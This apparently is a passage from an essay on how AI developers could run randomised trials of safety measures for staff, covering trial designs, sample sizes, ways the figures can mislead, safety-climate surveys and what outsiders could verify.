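The company should assign whole teams rather than individuals, since an engineer who has taken a course will talk about it with the person at the next desk. Suppose it wants to compare a half-day exercise in finding hidden routes to the internet with a changed review group, in which someone from outside the project, with nothing to gain from the launch, has to agree to each test setup. It can divide its teams at random into four groups:

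| | Usual review | Changed review group |
|---|---|---|
| **No exercise** | Neither remedy | Review only |
| **Exercise** | Training only | Both remedies |

This layout lets the company include every team in two comparisons. It can compare the half of the teams that do the exercise with the half that don't, and the teams whose review group has an outside reviewer with those whose review group doesn't. The comparisons are simplest if the exercise works about equally well with and without the outside reviewer. Checking that assumption properly could take about four times as many teams.

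Random assignment can still put most of the teams that run hacking tests into one group by chance. The company can prevent this by sorting teams by type of work first and drawing lots within each type. Managers of the comparison teams may also object to going without the remedy. *Reflection on modern methods* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2020) describes a waitlist, in which the comparison teams receive the remedy at the end if it has worked.

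A stepped-wedge trial instead assigns the order in which teams adopt a measure. Every team starts with the usual practice, and a few switch at a time until all have changed. For example, a company with 24 teams and enough outside reviewers to add four teams a month could draw lots to decide which four go next. The design suits a company that has already decided to introduce a measure but can't do so everywhere at once. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* points out that the design is harder to justify if nobody doubts that the measure works and the company is delaying it for some teams mainly to collect data.

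The weakness of this design is that most of the results without the measure come from earlier months than the results with it. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* suggests that such trials are better described as before-and-after studies with a random order. The timing matters because other events between the earlier and later months could also affect the results. For example, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October warned that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from speaking openly, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported.

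Suppose OpenAI had been phasing in a new review procedure from August to December, and staff recorded fewer concerns after the dismissals. Most teams would have had the new procedure by then, so it might have seemed to have caused the drop. In a trial that ran all the groups side by side, the dismissals would have reached every group at the same time. Statistical models can adjust a stepped-wedge trial for such events, but they often assume that an event affects every team equally. A safety team would probably react more strongly to these dismissals than a team that works on payments.

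Hemming and Taljaard therefore generally prefer side-by-side groups where feasible. Such groups are also the natural way to compare training with organisational change, because a stepped-wedge trial of one measure compares it only with usual practice.

### What a company can't assign to a team

Some organisational changes reach everyone at once. A company can't give half its teams a different chief executive, and a promise to delay a launch affects staff who weren't meant to hear it. The company could try a new bonus scheme in some teams, but the other teams would soon find out.

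Kroll and colleagues object more broadly to treating safety culture as an instrument that a company can deploy. In their view, culture affects which safe actions staff regard as possible and legitimate, but it doesn't carry out those actions. If they are right, a trial can test an approval rule but not the culture that makes the rule work. The same rule might halve the number of skipped checks at a company where junior staff can overrule senior staff, but have no effect where they can't. This is a good reason to repeat the trial at other companies before relying on its result there, though the result is still just as useful to the company that ran it.

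### How many teams it takes

Suppose teams currently skip 20% of required checks and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 12%. A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed in each group, which researchers call an arm:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.20 and *p*₂ is 0.12. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if the remedy does nothing, the trial has a 5% chance of reporting a difference anyway. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that if the remedy really does reduce skipping to 12%, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is:

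*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1056) / 0.0064 ≈ 326 decisions per arm

This assumes that every decision is independent. In practice, people in the same team share a manager and a deadline, so their decisions tend to be alike, and the twentieth decision from a team adds less information than the first. The intra-team correlation measures this likeness, from 0 if teammates' decisions are no more alike than those of people in different teams to 1 if everyone in a team always does the same thing. With an average rate of 20%, even a correlation of 0.05 means that roughly a third of teams have underlying rates below 11% or above 29%.

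With *m* decisions per team and a correlation of ρ (rho), the company has to multiply its sample by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

The trial needs about 636 decisions per arm, or 32 teams making 20 decisions each. This assumes a correlation of 0.05 between decisions made by the same team, and the company should estimate the real figure from old logs before the trial starts. A correlation of 0.01 would reduce the number to 20 teams per arm, while 0.10 would raise it to 48.

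Running the trial for longer reduces the number of teams needed, but only up to a point. With 100 decisions per team instead of 20, the company would still need 20 teams per arm, and it would need at least 17 however long the trial ran.

With 64 teams, 16 in each of the four groups, the company could find out whether training works and whether the changed review group works, but probably not which works better. Only the teams given a single remedy help to compare the two. If training reduced skipping to 16% and the changed review group reduced it to 12%, detecting that four-point gap would take 115 teams in each of the single-remedy groups.

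Few developers could supply that many. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column, reports an outside estimate that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together have more than 11,000 employees. With eight people per team, 64 teams would require 512 employees and 230 teams would require 1,840, all in jobs where they regularly make the kind of decision being counted. A large developer might manage the smaller trial by itself, but the larger one would probably need several companies.

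### A company with fewer teams

A company with only 20 suitable teams could assign 10 to each of a trial's two arms and record 20 decisions per team. If a remedy cut skipping from 20% to 12%, the trial would detect the effect only about one time in three. It could reliably detect only a fall to about 7%.

The trial could still be informative if the company reports a confidence interval and not just whether the result was significant. If the rate of skipping were 20% without the remedy and 12% with it, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 18 percentage points to a rise of 2, so the remedy is unlikely to have done much harm. Reporting only that it "had no significant effect" would be technically correct but would mislead most colleagues.

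Comparing each team with itself makes better use of a small number of teams, which is why *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* calls stepped-wedge and crossover trials more efficient. In a crossover trial, each team tries both conditions, in random order. But Hemming and Taljaard warn that stepped-wedge trials are especially prone to bias when they involve a few very different groups, and most small developers have only a few, very different teams. In a crossover trial, the company can withdraw an outside reviewer after two months, but engineers who have taken a course will still remember it when their team switches conditions.

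A company that only wants to evaluate the reviewer can assign him at random to individual tests instead of whole teams. Every team then contributes to both arms, so about 326 decisions per arm would be enough, or about 41 from each of 16 teams. However, an engineer who had to explain her setup to a reviewer in one test may be more careful in a later test without one, which would understate the reviewer's effect.

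Small developers could also pool their results. Four companies with 16 teams each would together have the 64 teams they need. They would have to agree on what counts as a skipped check, but they wouldn't have to show one another their models.

### How the figures can mislead

A remedy can look better or worse than it is for several reasons. One is that people determined to game a measurement will always find a way, just as the blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, argues they will with a rule.

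| What happens | How it distorts the result | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed teams behave better only while someone is watching | The remedy looks better than it is | Count again, unannounced, three months later |
| Staff move risky decisions to private channels or unregistered tests | Better than it is | Compare registered tests with hardware logs |
| Staff report more of the problems that already existed | Worse than it is | Plant harmless faults and see what share staff report |
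| Staff tick the box without doing the check | Better than it is | Repeat a random sample of "completed" checks |
| Staff take new risks because a reviewer is there to catch them | Better than it is | Record which safeguards each test switches off |
| Reviewers delay tests that were safe | Better than it is, because the count leaves out a cost | Record days lost and judge each delay afterwards |

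Being watched can also make the remedy look weaker than it is. If the trial makes everyone more careful, including the teams with no remedy, the gap between the groups shrinks. Using logs that the company would have kept anyway reduces this problem, because nobody has to observe the engineers in person.

Moving a few decisions out of sight can be enough to make a failed intervention look successful. Suppose each team with a reviewer runs 20 tests, registers 18 of them and skips the check in 12% of those. It runs the other two on an engineer's own account, also without the check. The true rate of skipped checks is then about 21% ((0.12 × 18 + 2) ÷ 20), slightly worse than the 20% in teams without a reviewer, while the official figures show a fall to 12%.

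A rise in recorded concerns may only reflect better reporting. To allow for this, an assessor could tell all staff that some faults will be artificial, then plant 40 harmless ones in each arm, such as a wrong label on a test environment. Suppose staff report 16 of the planted faults and 20 real concerns under the usual practice, and 28 of the planted faults and 28 real concerns under the new one. The best estimate of the real number of problems is then 50 under the usual practice (20 ÷ 0.4) and 40 under the new one (28 ÷ 0.7). Recorded concerns have risen by 40%, although the estimated number of problems has fallen by 20%. The estimates are only valid if staff report planted faults about as readily as real ones.

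A reviewer can also make a team bolder. An engineer who would never switch off the monitor on her own may do it when the reviewer is in the meeting, assuming he would have objected if it mattered. She completes every required check, so the main outcome improves even though the test is more dangerous than before.

Developers already expect safety measures to cause delays. OpenAI said in November that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Suppose that in a trial, outside reviewers hold up 30 tests for two days each, and the assessor later finds a real fault in 12 of them. The other 18 tests account for 36 days of unnecessary delay, or three days for each fault caught. Whether catching the faults justifies that delay depends on the faults, but a company that counts only skipped checks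 won't know how much time it lost.

### Asking staff about safety climate

A questionnaire is much cheaper than combing through logs, so a company may want to use one as its main outcome, but workers' ratings of their company's safety climate are only weakly linked to accidents and injuries. In *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018) pooled 120 samples with 81,213 workers. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, better ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with safe behaviour but only −0.14 with accidents and injuries. Differences in ratings accounted for only about 2% of the differences in accidents and injuries.

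The 0.49 is probably too high, because Jiang and colleagues refer to the behaviour as self-reported, and people who rate their company generously may also rate themselves generously. The −0.14 may be too close to zero, since many injuries go unreported and a single worker's injuries depend a good deal on luck.

Answers averaged over a whole group predict injuries somewhat better. *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a meta-analysis from 2010, found a correlation of −0.24 between a group's climate score and its later injuries, but a correlation of −0.29 between injuries and later climate scores. Accidents seem to lower people's opinion of safety at least as reliably as a low opinion predicts accidents, so a bad score may partly reflect past accidents. Each figure comes from only about ten studies. The climate scores also predicted injuries less well over longer periods, which is a reason to repeat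 a survey every few months.

In these studies, perceptions of managers' commitment to safety predicted later injuries most consistently (−0.30). Questions about how dangerous the job is exaggerated the link between safety climate and past injuries, because they measure the work and not the company's priorities. An AI developer's survey should therefore ask whether managers would delay a launch, and leave out questions about how dangerous its models are.

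Jiang and colleagues also found that questions written for a particular industry were more closely related to safe behaviour than general ones (0.53 against 0.47). In one questionnaire, lorry drivers say whether management cares more about on-time delivery than about their safety. An AI developer could ask about the launch date instead. But general questions better predicted errors, near misses and similar events, so it makes sense to include both kinds. All this research concerns other industries, and mostly dangers to the workers themselves, whereas an engineer who leaves a connection open mainly endangers other people.

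Confidentiality is a practical difficulty. *When technology is not enough* (2025), a study of security culture at an industrial organisation, promised staff that nobody would link their answers to them or their units in any evaluation. Such promises encourage honesty, but researchers running a trial need to know at least which arm each answer came from, and ideally which team. An outside assessor could hold the team codes and give the company only the averages for each arm, as long as staff are told about this arrangement before they answer.

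### What outsiders could check

If a company announced only that a new procedure had cut skipped checks by 40%, outsiders could not tell whether this was true. They could judge the claim much better if the company also published its original definition of a skipped check, the number of teams in each arm, which teams dropped out, and the raw counts for every outcome. For example, a fall from 128 skipped checks in 640 tests to 77 in 640 is much stronger evidence if it comes from 64 teams than if it comes from four.

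An assessor couldn't tell from published counts whether staff had moved their riskier tests elsewhere. They would have to check inside the company, preferably with access to internal messages, which NPR reported that OpenAI's assessors lack. Hardware logs would partly substitute for the messages.

Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI are a better model for publishing the results. Its reports will describe its methods and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. On similar terms, researchers running a trial could keep the details of a dangerous test secret and still publish the number of skipped checks.

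Safety ratings could then use stronger evidence than policies and press reports. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, had seven experts grade nine AI companies using public data and the companies' own answers. The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reported that four of the companies didn't respond to the institute's survey. The institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), an earlier assessment of how openly staff could report problems, noted in Anthropic's favour that there had been no publicly known incidents of whistleblowing or retaliation since the summer. That could mean staff had nothing to complain about, or that nobody dared to complain in public.

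Companies will be keener to publish good results than bad ones. They could counter this by publicly registering each trial before it starts, stating the main outcome it will measure and its end date. A company could still withhold the result, but readers would at least know that it existed.
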